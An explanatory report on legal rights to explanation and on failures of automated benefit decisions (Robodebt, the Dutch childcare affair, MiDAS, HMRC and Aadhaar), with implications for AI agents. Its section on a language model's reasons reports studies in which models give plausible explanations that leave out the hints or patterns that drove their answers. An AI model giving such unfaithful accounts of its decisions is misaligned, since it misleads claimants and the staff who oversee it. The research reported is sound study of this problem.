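The leading EU ruling on explanations is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that suggested her credit was very good, which contradicted the refusal.

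An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the applicant should receive the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard. The explanation must let them see which of their data the company used, even if the system is complex. For credit scoring, it might be enough to show how the result would have changed if the data had been different.

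A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from disclosure. If a supplier refused to reveal how its AI agent worked, the agency using it would have to follow the same procedure.

An agency could not satisfy this ruling by sending the parent the agent's full log. It is more useful to tell the parent what would have changed the result, for example "with a monthly income below €2,000, you would have qualified". That statement is easy to verify if fixed code compares income with a ceiling. It is much less reliable if a language model makes the whole decision, because the model may take different steps when staff rerun the case. If the corrected wage led to approval in 90 runs out of 100, the agency could not honestly tell the parent that the wage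 explained the refusal.

### Newer rights in the EU, the UK and Australia

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. As the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* sets out, a person significantly affected by a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The list includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The list has no general entry for tax assessment, so an AI agent that assesses tax may fall outside it.

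Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as reported by the law firm Arthur Cox, a system stays on the high-risk list even if a human is involved, and linked agents count as one system if their combined work serves a high-risk purpose. The right to an explanation could therefore help a parent whose caseworker genuinely made the decision with an agent's help, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR does not cover. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right is useful even if the GDPR already guarantees an explanation.

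The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that a disclaimer does not exempt a product from high-risk status if its supplier markets it for high-risk uses. An agency that repurposes a general office agent for benefit claims may take on the supplier's legal duties as well as its own.

Most of these duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment published on EUR-Lex, moved the start date for the listed high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date moved partly because the technical standards were late, and only one had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps updated. Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for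 public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that launched its agent in November 2027 could thus have more than two and a half years to comply.

It is less clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The amendment did not postpone the article, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies them does not apply until December 2027. A court could reasonably hold that nobody can use the right before then. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

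The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the UK's version of Article 22. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful grounds, although tighter limits remain for health data and other special categories. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. Under the Act, the parent would keep most of the EU's safeguards, but the agency would no longer need a specific law authorising automation. The ICO cautions that because agents take so many actions, people may have fewer opportunities to intervene meaningfully.

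Australia's new duty, due to start on 10 December 2026, is broader in scope but gives individuals much less. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies, must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make and the kinds of personal information those programs use. The duty extends to programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to a decision, so it should cover many agents that only advise staff. The parent could learn from the policy that the agency uses software to assess rent support, but not that their own claim failed because of an old wage record.

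### A language model's reasons

The requirement to explain what the system "actually applied" is difficult for agents to meet. If a caseworker asks the agent why it refused the claim, the language model generates an answer the same way it generates any other text. The answer can be fluent and consistent with the file without describing what produced the refusal.

Experiments show that a language model's explanation of its answer can omit what influenced it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, and they wrote plausible arguments for their wrong answers that almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that writes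 out its reasoning first, the model acknowledged the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an agency would need evidence of that before relying on an agent's explanation of its own decision.

Human officials, like AI agents, can give reasons for a decision that played no part in making it. A caseworker may refuse a claim in haste, for example, and write acceptable reasons for it days later. Courts usually check whether the stated facts are true, whether the law makes them relevant and whether they support the result, rather than trying to reconstruct the official's thinking. On this view, an agent's reasons could be legally adequate even if they do not accurately describe how it reached the decision. Unlike an agent, however, an official can give evidence under oath and be disciplined for lying.

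The better reply is to give reasons that don't depend on the model's account of itself, much as Citron proposed with audit trails. The agent would record that the earnings register showed €2,600 a month on 3 March and identify the clause that sets the ceiling at €2,000. Fixed code would compare the two numbers and insert them into the refusal letter. Anyone could then repeat the comparison, and the parent would immediately see that the wage was out of date.

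This works well for income ceilings but less well for legal questions such as whether two people live as a couple or whether a claimant had a good excuse for missing a deadline. The answers to those questions depend on how the agent weighed the facts, and its record can show only which facts it considered. It is safer for an official to examine the evidence, decide such questions and write the reasons.

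Recorded facts can also hide bias in what the agent looked for. Suppose it opens uploaded payslips less often when the claimant has a foreign name. Every refusal letter would correctly state the wage in the register and the ceiling, and no single claimant could detect the pattern. Someone would have to compare which documents the agent opened and which it ignored across many claims.

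## Public inquiries into automated benefit decisions

Some of the best evidence on how automated use of citizen records harms people comes from public inquiries and related lawsuits. An inquiry can compare thousands of files, while a tribunal hearing one family's appeal sees only one. Inquiries can also compel officials to produce the emails, legal advice and test results behind the decisions. The four systems described here applied fixed rules or a statistical score and were not language-model agents, but each stopped or reclaimed families' money using records that a public body could already obtain.

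### How Robodebt turned a discrepancy into a debt

Robodebt was an Australian debt recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) spent almost a year investigating it, and *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints the commission's account of how the scheme worked.

Australian income support depends on what a person earns each fortnight. Recipients reported their earnings to Centrelink, the payments service of the Department of Human Services. Employers separately told the tax office what they had paid each worker, often as one total for the year. The department had matched the two records for years. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year individually. They contacted the person and, if a discrepancy remained unexplained, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records.

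In 2015 the government decided to pursue 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years. It expected this measure to provide most of the A$1.7 billion that a wider package would save over five years. Officers could not have worked through so many files by hand, so the department wrote to people and told them to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the tax office's figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then recalculated the benefit and treated any excess as a debt. The department could add a 10% penalty and take the money from current benefits or tax refunds.

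This reversed the burden of proof. Officers had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now recipients had to show that it did not, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

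### The averaging error

Suppose a person earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, and earns nothing and rightly claims benefit in the other 13. Their employer reports A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
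| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Correct reduction in benefit | None, as the person did not claim | A$0 |
| Reduction after averaging | None, as the person did not claim | A$425 |

The averaged income exceeds the threshold by A$850, and the A$425 is half of that excess. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to an invented debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty.

Both records in this example are correct. The person earned A$26,000 over the year and nothing while on benefit. The mistake was using a yearly total to work out income in individual fortnights. Averaging is safe only if the person earned the same amount every fortnight, which is a poor assumption about people who need income support for part of a year. The online form made things worse because it did not warn people how the department would use their answer, so someone who truthfully confirmed the A$26,000 still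 got the debt.

Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, pointed out the problem in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that his reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that" (*Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*).

### One debt from beginning to end

The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019) describes the case of Deanna Amato, who worked at a café, began full-time study in early 2012 and received a student benefit from that April. The tax office recorded her income for the year as A$24,811, an average of A$949.05 a fortnight. The department used this average instead of the income she had declared, and calculated that she owed A$2,924.28, plus a penalty of A$291.10.

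Amato knew nothing about it. In September 2017 the department had written to an address she had left three years earlier. The post office reported that letter as delivered, which was enough for the case to proceed. The next registered letter came back. In February 2018 an officer phoned on two consecutive days and left messages. Less than an hour after the second call, an officer applied the averaged figure. In September 2018 the government took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87. Her accountant told her about this in January 2019.

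When Amato complained, an officer corrected a start date, averaged the income again and arrived at A$2,504.42. She sued in June 2019. The department then used its legal powers to demand records from the café and her bank, and the café's arrived within a week. They showed that the department had overpaid her by A$1.48 in one fortnight and underpaid her by A$486.64 in two others.

Officials took part at almost every stage of Amato's case. One ticked boxes to confirm they had checked her file, which contained the income she had declared in 2012. But the department's manual barred officers from relying on a person's declared income unless they could verify it by talking to that person. An officer who followed the manual and could not reach Amato had almost no way to get the right answer, and human review of this kind adds very little, however diligent the reviewer is.

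### Warnings that changed nothing

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which set benefits policy, warned that averaging might not fit a statute based on actual fortnightly income. A memo to ministers in February 2015 said that the law would have to change. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved further work, including on the necessary legislation. Eleven days later, a draft of the Cabinet proposal said that no legislation was needed. The draft did not mention averaging, and it falsely said that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

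Only about 40% of people in the 2015 pilots made contact, so the department could expect to average the income of most of the others. It nevertheless expanded from a limited release of around 1,000 people to 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online programme. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes a whistleblower's complaint that staff could not check the results against evidence people had already supplied.

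People who appealed often won, but their wins did not help other recipients. By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions, according to Justice Murphy in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The department corrected the individual debts but kept using averaging. An appeal by the department would have led to a binding ruling, but it did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily find them.

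Outside scrutiny also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law, after officials had given a false account of the earlier legal advice. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says that in July a tax office official told the department to "cease and desist" until it gave an assurance about how it was using its data. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft that averaging was not permissible. Social Services never had the advice finalised and, according to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, did not disclose it to Human Services, which was still collecting the debts.

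Amato's lawsuit and an earlier one forced the government to act. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged data could not prove a debt without evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged data. It also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of Amato's refund had been unlawful, according to The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*.

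The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that one official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services during the drafting of the Cabinet submission, and another by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

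### Refunds and two settlements

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, and it collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest. A class action settlement, which Murphy approved in 2021, added A$112 million. Murphy called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

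The Royal Commission changed that assessment by releasing thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants sought to reopen the settlement, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was. The government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, of which A$475 million is compensation. Justice Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026 and considered the case for misconduct particularly strong from 2017 onwards (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Without the inquiry's power to compel evidence, the people affected would probably have received several hundred million dollars less.

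Those who repaid an averaged debt they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any loss. Most others with an averaged debt can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death. The settlement pays nothing to people whose debts were based on payslips or other details they supplied in response to a letter. One objector complained that victims once again had to produce evidence from a time when they were least able to gather it. Beach considered the requirement proportionate because it keeps the fund from being spent on unfounded claims.

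About 116,000 people have registered. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated on 21 October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments are due to start in mid-2028. The government is also changing the law so that the compensation does not count as income and therefore does not reduce people's benefits (Department of Social Services, *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*). The court awarded A$35 million to the company that helped finance the litigation, and the company has appealed over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*).

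### Which duties Robodebt broke

The clearest failure was in people's ability to challenge decisions. People did not receive letters, could not see how the department had calculated the debt, and had to disprove it with documents that many no longer had. Even when an appeal succeeded, the department kept using the same method.

The data matching probably breached purpose limitation too. Australian law let the tax office disclose income data for administering social security law. But the tax office told the Royal Commission that it had taken no specific steps to check that every use was lawful, and the protocol describing the data matching was out of date. The commission saw "a serious question" about whether the disclosures were lawful, but did not decide it. The problem resembles that in *Bara*, where the agencies' own paperwork could not make up for the missing legal basis.

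It is harder to say whether the department complied with data minimisation. It used income data on hundreds of thousands of people without first checking whether their own files explained the discrepancy, but it used too little information for each decision. The yearly total revealed less about a person than a set of payslips, but it was not enough to settle the legal question. Data minimisation does not entitle an agency to base a decision on a crude figure just because the precise one is more intrusive.

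The main faults lay in the averaging rule and the institution. The early software had bugs, such as counting the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, but a program without bugs would still have averaged people's earnings.

The Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automation in government services that would provide a clear route to review and require business rules and algorithms to be published. It also recommended an audit body for automated decisions and a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia.

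### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the tax administration pays parents a childcare allowance in advance, and parents must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, officials interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share lost the allowance for the whole year. A parent who could not account for €200 of their share might have to repay €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted this interpretation until October 2019.

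From 2013 the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to help decide which benefit applications officials would check. The model scored each application on many indicators, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that officials reviewing high-scoring applications were not told why the model had selected them. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that the tax administration had kept records of a second nationality for about 1.4 million Dutch citizens, although it did not need this information to assess their claims. The authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

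A parliamentary committee called the result "unprecedented injustice" in the title of its December 2020 report, which criticised parliament and the courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the following month. Here too, officials had received a clear internal warning from a senior legal adviser, who wrote in 2017 that the administration had acted wrongly towards a group of about 300 families and should compensate them. The administration did not follow the advice. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

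Officials failed in all three duties: they held data on second nationalities that they did not need, they reused nationality to look for fraud, and parents struggled to learn what they had done wrong or to see their complete files. The model's design and data directed suspicion unfairly, but the model did not set the size of the debts. A parent picked at random would have faced the same ruinous repayment, so removing nationality from the model would have spread the harm more evenly without reducing it much. The all-or-nothing rule and the institution that kept defending it caused most of the harm. The SyRI court judgment, by contrast, concerned the linking of data rather than what officials did to people afterwards.

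### Michigan's automated fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) began handling the state's unemployment insurance in October 2013. It compared people's weekly claims with the wages employers reported each quarter. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly over the whole period, so someone who lost a job halfway through a quarter appeared to have worked while claiming.

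Unlike Robodebt, MiDAS also found people guilty of fraud. It sent people a questionnaire about the discrepancy, often to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. If they did not answer within about ten days, the system could enter a finding of fraud without anyone examining the case. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and seized wages and tax refunds to collect it.

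The state's unemployment agency first reviewed 22,427 of these automated fraud findings and reversed 93% of them. A wider review in 2017 found that roughly 85% of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were roughly 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. These percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims. Fraud requires intent, so some people the agency cleared may still have received too much by mistake.

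Cases involving staff had about half the error rate, but staff involvement may not explain the difference. The agency did not assign cases to staff at random, and the cases they handled may have had better evidence. Even with staff involved, an error rate of 44% for fraud accusations is terrible, and it fits with experiments in which officials overlook a computer's mistakes.

In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages if it took their property without due process. The state had already refunded about $20 million, and it settled the case for another $20 million.

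The right to challenge decisions failed completely for people who never saw the questionnaire. The rule that treated not replying as fraud was the main fault, and the institution was to blame for letting software apply it without checking the results. Spreading quarterly wages over individual weeks had already created false discrepancies. There is less evidence of a breach of purpose limitation, since employers reported wages partly so that the state could run unemployment insurance.

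### Travel records and child benefit in the UK

In 2025 HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, started using Home Office travel records to find people who were still claiming child benefit after moving abroad. Families can generally keep the benefit during short absences. HMRC looked for parents who had apparently left the country without returning, and it suspended payments to about 23,500 families.

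Many of the families had only been on holiday. Families from Northern Ireland who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin left no record of their return, because there are no routine passport checks at the Irish land border. Other parents had booked a flight but never boarded it. The families had to prove that they lived in the UK after their payments had already stopped. After reports in The Guardian and the Belfast news site The Detail, HMRC apologised, reviewed the cases and found that most of the families were still eligible.

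In its pilot, HMRC compared the travel data with payroll records, which would often show that a parent was still working in the UK. When it expanded the programme, it dropped this check to streamline the process, then restored it after the complaints. It also began giving parents a month to respond before it stopped their payments.

The data was badly incomplete, unlike in the Robodebt example. The rule made the gaps dangerous by treating a missing return journey as evidence of emigration, and HMRC had removed a payroll check that would have caught many of the mistakes. The right to challenge decisions failed because families could respond only after they had lost the money. It is less clear whether purpose limitation was breached, because border records and child benefit serve quite different purposes but the transfer may well have had a legal basis. Data minimisation again conflicted with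 protecting people, since the payroll check that would have protected them required HMRC to read more personal data.

No judge-led inquiry has examined the suspensions. The public evidence comes mostly from journalists and HMRC's answers to a parliamentary committee. As a result, much less is known about who approved the change and what warnings they had.

### The limits of learning from scandals

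Governments set up inquiries after disasters, rather than when a tax office matches records every year and corrects its mistakes, or when a city finds the problem first, as Amsterdam did when it piloted a welfare fraud model and abandoned it. Inquiries therefore cannot show how often data matching works well, or whether automated decisions are worse on average than those of overworked officials. Often they cannot measure the benefits of the systems that failed either. The Robodebt Royal Commission, for example, could not say how many of the recovered debts were too small to cover the cost of collection.

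Hindsight can also distort an inquiry's account of events. A warning that looks decisive in a commission's report may have been one of hundreds of documents an official received that month. This should make readers cautious about claims that a disaster was obvious from the start, though it is a weak excuse for Robodebt because many people raised the same objection over five years.

Before Robodebt, the department had long matched the same tax data with the same benefit files, but officers investigated the discrepancies, and this had not caused a comparable scandal. This suggests the way the department used the matches did more harm than the matching itself. The comparison is imperfect because officers had chosen the most suspicious files and the commission's account gives no error rate for their work.

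### What carries over to AI agents

The problem of how to treat silence carries over most directly to AI agents. An agent could write to the parent's old address, wait 28 days and take the lack of a reply as confirmation that the wage in the register was right. Clearer wording would not help if the letter went to the wrong address. An unanswered letter is a good reason to pause a case or pass it to an official, but it is not evidence of income.

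An agent instructed to average income will probably do so. A language model may flag the conflict with the statute, but people also objected to Robodebt, and nobody with the power to stop it had a reason to listen. If a parent wins an appeal and staff correct only that claim, the agent will make the same mistake for the next family. Somebody has to be responsible for updating the agent's instructions after appeal decisions.

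The error rates in these inquiries do not indicate how often a language model would misjudge a claim. MiDAS's 93%, for example, reflects software that treated silence as fraud. The inquiries also provide little information about mistakes specific to agents, such as opening a health record without being told to.

Agents could make compensation harder. Robodebt applied one formula, so the government could search for and cancel every averaged debt, and one court declaration could cover hundreds of thousands of people. But an agent might ignore a payslip in one case and misread a separation date in another. Lawyers would struggle to find a common fault, and investigators might have to reopen every file.

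An agent could do much of the work that Robodebt eliminated to save money. Amato's employer answered within a week once the department asked. An agent could have sent such a request in each of the 866,857 cases at little cost, and the replies would have exposed many invented debts. But each request would also have revealed to an employer that a current or former worker had claimed benefits, which discloses more than necessary if the agency could have settled the matter another way. The agent should start with what the person declared at the time and any evidence already on file, then ask the person, and contact the employer or the bank only if a substantial sum is still in doubt.

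## Field trials and surveys of Aadhaar

India has had two very large randomised trials of fingerprint checks for people receiving benefits. In each, a state government introduced the checks, and researchers chose at random which areas went first. Such trials come much closer than an inquiry can to showing how the same people would have fared without the new system. The later trial used Aadhaar, the identity number the Indian government has issued to nearly everyone in the country. An AI agent handling Indian welfare claims would depend on the same checks, though neither trial involved one.

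### How Aadhaar works

To enrol, a person gives the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) their name, gender, date of birth and address, all ten fingerprints, scans of both irises and a photograph. UIDAI compares the biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. If it finds no match, it issues a random 12-digit Aadhaar number. People who cannot provide some or all of the biometrics have a separate process, according to UIDAI's *Annual Report 2024-25* (2025). By March 2026 Aadhaar had about 1.34 billion living holders, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau release *UIDAI enabling multi-modal authentication, facilitating periodic updation of details and strengthening infrastructure* (2026).

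Suppose a widow goes to a ration shop for her monthly rice. The shop's machine sends her Aadhaar number and fingerprint to UIDAI, which replies only "yes" or "no". She could instead authenticate with her face, her iris or a one-time code sent to her phone.

A second service, e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), discloses much more. Once the person has authenticated, UIDAI sends the organisation their name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph. In 2024–25 organisations made 22.4 billion yes-or-no requests and 4.7 billion e-KYC requests, so about one request in six returned personal data. That share is growing. In November 2025 e-KYC requests were more than 24% higher than a year earlier, while total authentications were about 8.5% higher, according to PIB's *UIDAI records 231 crore Aadhaar authentication transactions in November* (2025).

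Two organisations that both hold someone's Aadhaar number can use it to join their files. To make this harder, people can give out a virtual ID, a replaceable 16-digit number that stands in for the real one. They can also lock their Aadhaar number, after which only the virtual ID works.

Aadhaar affects benefits mainly through linking, which Indian officials call "seeding". A ration department records the Aadhaar number of each person on a ration card. For cash benefits, the body that runs India's retail payment systems keeps a table matching Aadhaar numbers to bank accounts, so a ministry can pay someone using only their Aadhaar number. The table covered 868 million numbers in March 2025. The bank knows the customer's Aadhaar number, but UIDAI does not know the customer's account. Estonia's X-Road, by contrast, carries the records themselves between agencies.

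UIDAI logs which organisation checks someone's identity and when, but not why, a design it calls "purpose-agnostic". This avoids creating a central file on everything people do, but it also means UIDAI cannot enforce purpose limitation on individual requests. In 2017 the phone company Airtel used Aadhaar checks on its mobile customers to open accounts for them at its payments bank, and cooking-gas subsidies began flowing into accounts that many customers did not know they had. UIDAI suspended Airtel's e-KYC licence only after people complained. For the same reason, UIDAI cannot tell from its logs whether a failed fingerprint check left someone without a month's food.

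### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

The earlier trial used a state smartcard that worked much as Aadhaar payments were meant to. In *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) randomised the order in which 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, home to 19 million people, received the card. It covered pensions and a scheme that guarantees rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Locally hired bank staff checked each recipient's fingerprint and paid them in cash in their village.

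After two years, only about half of the payments in the treated areas used the new system. The researchers nevertheless compared everyone in those areas with everyone in the control areas, so their results measure the effect of the rollout in practice, including its delays.

Workers spent 22 minutes less collecting each payment and received it six to ten days sooner. Household earnings from the jobs scheme rose by 24% although the government spent no more on it, because less of the money went missing before reaching them. This leakage fell by an estimated 41% in the jobs scheme and 47% in pensions. Officials had been reporting work in the names of real people who had neither worked nor been paid. This became harder when the named person had to collect the wage, and the share of households that actually got work rose from 42% to about 49%. There was no sign that poorer or more vulnerable households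 lost out.

The gains seem to have had two causes, the new payment staff and the card itself. Payments were faster in the villages that switched, even for people without a card, which suggests that the new staff were responsible. Leakage fell only among people who had the card. This comparison between people with and without cards is not experimental, because the researchers did not choose who got a card within a village.

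### Food rations in Jharkhand

The second trial was in Jharkhand, a poorer state, where licensed dealers sell heavily subsidised grain. From 2016 the state gave the dealers machines that checked buyers' Aadhaar fingerprints. The same three economists randomised the rollout across 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries, and surveyed households to compare what they received with what the government had sent to the shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) is the final version of the study.

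The fingerprint check on its own did not reduce leakage, and it made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average household. Nearly a quarter of households had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the trial, and these households received rations worth about 10% less.

In mid-2017 the state started using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send, a step called reconciliation. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 kg and records sales of 8,000 kg. The state assumes that the shop still has 2,000 kg and sends only 8,000 kg the next month. If the dealer has already sold that 2,000 kg off the books, families who are owed 10,000 kg have to share 8,000 kg. The state's conclusion about the remaining stock is then false even if the sales record is accurate, much like the false conclusions drawn from correct yearly incomes under Robodebt.

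Leakage and the rations that people received both fell sharply during reconciliation. Households bore between about a fifth and a third of the cut in supply, and the rest was a reduction in leakage. The state suspended the policy within months, after an outcry. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms.

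In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, the economist Jean Drèze and co-authors argue that early summaries of these findings gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks had reduced leakage, when the study had produced none. They are right about the randomised part of the study. Leakage fell with reconciliation, which the state introduced everywhere at once, so the evidence that reconciliation caused the fall is a comparison over time. That is weaker than a randomised result, but the fall was so large and abrupt that another explanation is unlikely.

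### Why the results differed

| | Andhra Pradesh smartcards | Jharkhand fingerprint checks, before reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Food rations |
| Scale | 157 subdistricts, 19 million people | 132 subdistricts, 15 million beneficiaries |
| Leakage | Down 41% (wages) and 47% (pensions) | No reduction |
| Effort for recipients | Less | Slightly more |
| Access | No loss found | Benefits down about 10% for households with no linked number |

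The most important difference between Andhra Pradesh and Jharkhand is probably the kind of theft. A fingerprint shows that a particular person was present, which helps when officials collect wages in other people's names, as they did in Andhra Pradesh. It does little to stop a dealer from giving a real customer 20 kg and recording 25 kg, and this kind of underselling was the main problem in Jharkhand.

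The states also differed in how they treated people without working biometrics. Andhra Pradesh kept paying people who had no card, and the slow conversion that disappointed its senior officials may have protected recipients. Jharkhand's shops officially had fallbacks, such as a code sent to a phone or a written register, but the dealer controlled access to them.

Finally, Andhra Pradesh left its spending unchanged, so the money officials could no longer steal went to workers and pensioners. But reconciliation in Jharkhand was meant to cut the supply of grain, and any mistake in the records reduced somebody's ration.

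### How often authentication fails

In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that 12% of authentications for government services failed, up from 3.6% in 2013. Biometric Update's *Aadhaar authentication rate falls to 88 percent* adds that UIDAI counted a person as successful if any attempt on the same day worked, so the 12% excludes people who failed at first but got through later that day. The figure also does not measure lost benefits, because some of those who failed will have come back another day or sent a relative.

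Newer figures on authentication failures are of poor quality. Policy Circle's opinion piece *Aadhaar authentication failures trigger an invisible exclusion crisis* puts failures at 6.5% of about 312 million biometric attempts a month. It gives no source for the monthly total, which is hard to reconcile with UIDAI's count of 2.3 billion authentications in November 2025. Its complaint that UIDAI publishes no breakdown of failures by type of person is better founded.

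A breakdown would matter because failures cluster among certain people. Biometric Update's *High rates of Aadhaar biometric verification failure leads to UIDAI scrutiny* reports that in July 2025 members of the Indian parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that labourers' worn fingerprints and changes in elderly people's irises were blocking access to rations and paid work. A bricklayer with worn fingertips may fail every month, whereas if failures were random, most people would miss an occasional collection and succeed the next day.

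Household surveys measure lost benefits more directly. The consultancy Dalberg surveyed about 167,000 people for its 2019 *State of Aadhaar* report and found that 0.8% had lost access to a major welfare service for an Aadhaar-related reason. An earlier survey by the research organisation IDinsight estimated that Aadhaar-related problems kept 2.2% of ration recipients in rural Rajasthan from getting their food in a given month, while other problems, such as shops with no stock, affected 6.5%.

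These numbers suggest that Aadhaar is far from the main reason poor Indians miss out on benefits, though even 0.8% of India's adults would be several million people. The numbers also rely on people knowing why they were turned away, and a dealer who wants to keep the rice can falsely blame the machine.

### Savings claims and exclusion claims

In 2025 the government estimated that direct benefit transfers, most of which use Aadhaar, had saved it a total of 3.48 trillion rupees, more than half of it from food rations. The ration figure is based largely on multiplying the number of cancelled ration cards by the value of the subsidy, which treats every cancellation as a prevented fraud. But officials also cancel cards because someone has died, moved or become better off, which they could have found out without Aadhaar, and they cancel some by mistake.

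Jharkhand seems to have cancelled many cards by mistake. The economists who ran the trial traced a sample of the cards cancelled between 2016 and 2018 and found that nearly nine in ten belonged to real households. Some of those households may no longer have qualified, but very few of the cancelled cards belonged to the "ghosts" that officials claimed to have removed.

PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* describes a similar exercise on a national scale. Officials have identified 29.1 million "suspect" ration beneficiaries. The largest group, 22 million, was flagged for inactive ration cards. Some of these people have surely moved or died, but a person who stops going to the shop because their fingerprint fails month after month could look the same in the data. The parliamentary committee recommended verification drives, which is sensible as long as officials visit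 people before cancelling anything.

Critics rely on smaller surveys and individual cases. Drèze and co-authors surveyed about 900 households in Jharkhand in 2017 and found that compulsory fingerprint checks excluded people from rations, especially widows and the elderly, without stopping dealers from giving customers less than they were owed. The randomised trial later supported both findings, though its effects on the average household were smaller. Campaigners also documented deaths that they attributed to lost rations. The best known is the death of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old whose family's ration card had been cancelled because it was not linked to Aadhaar. Officials said she died of malaria. Such cases show how serious losing a ration can be, but they can't establish how often it happens.

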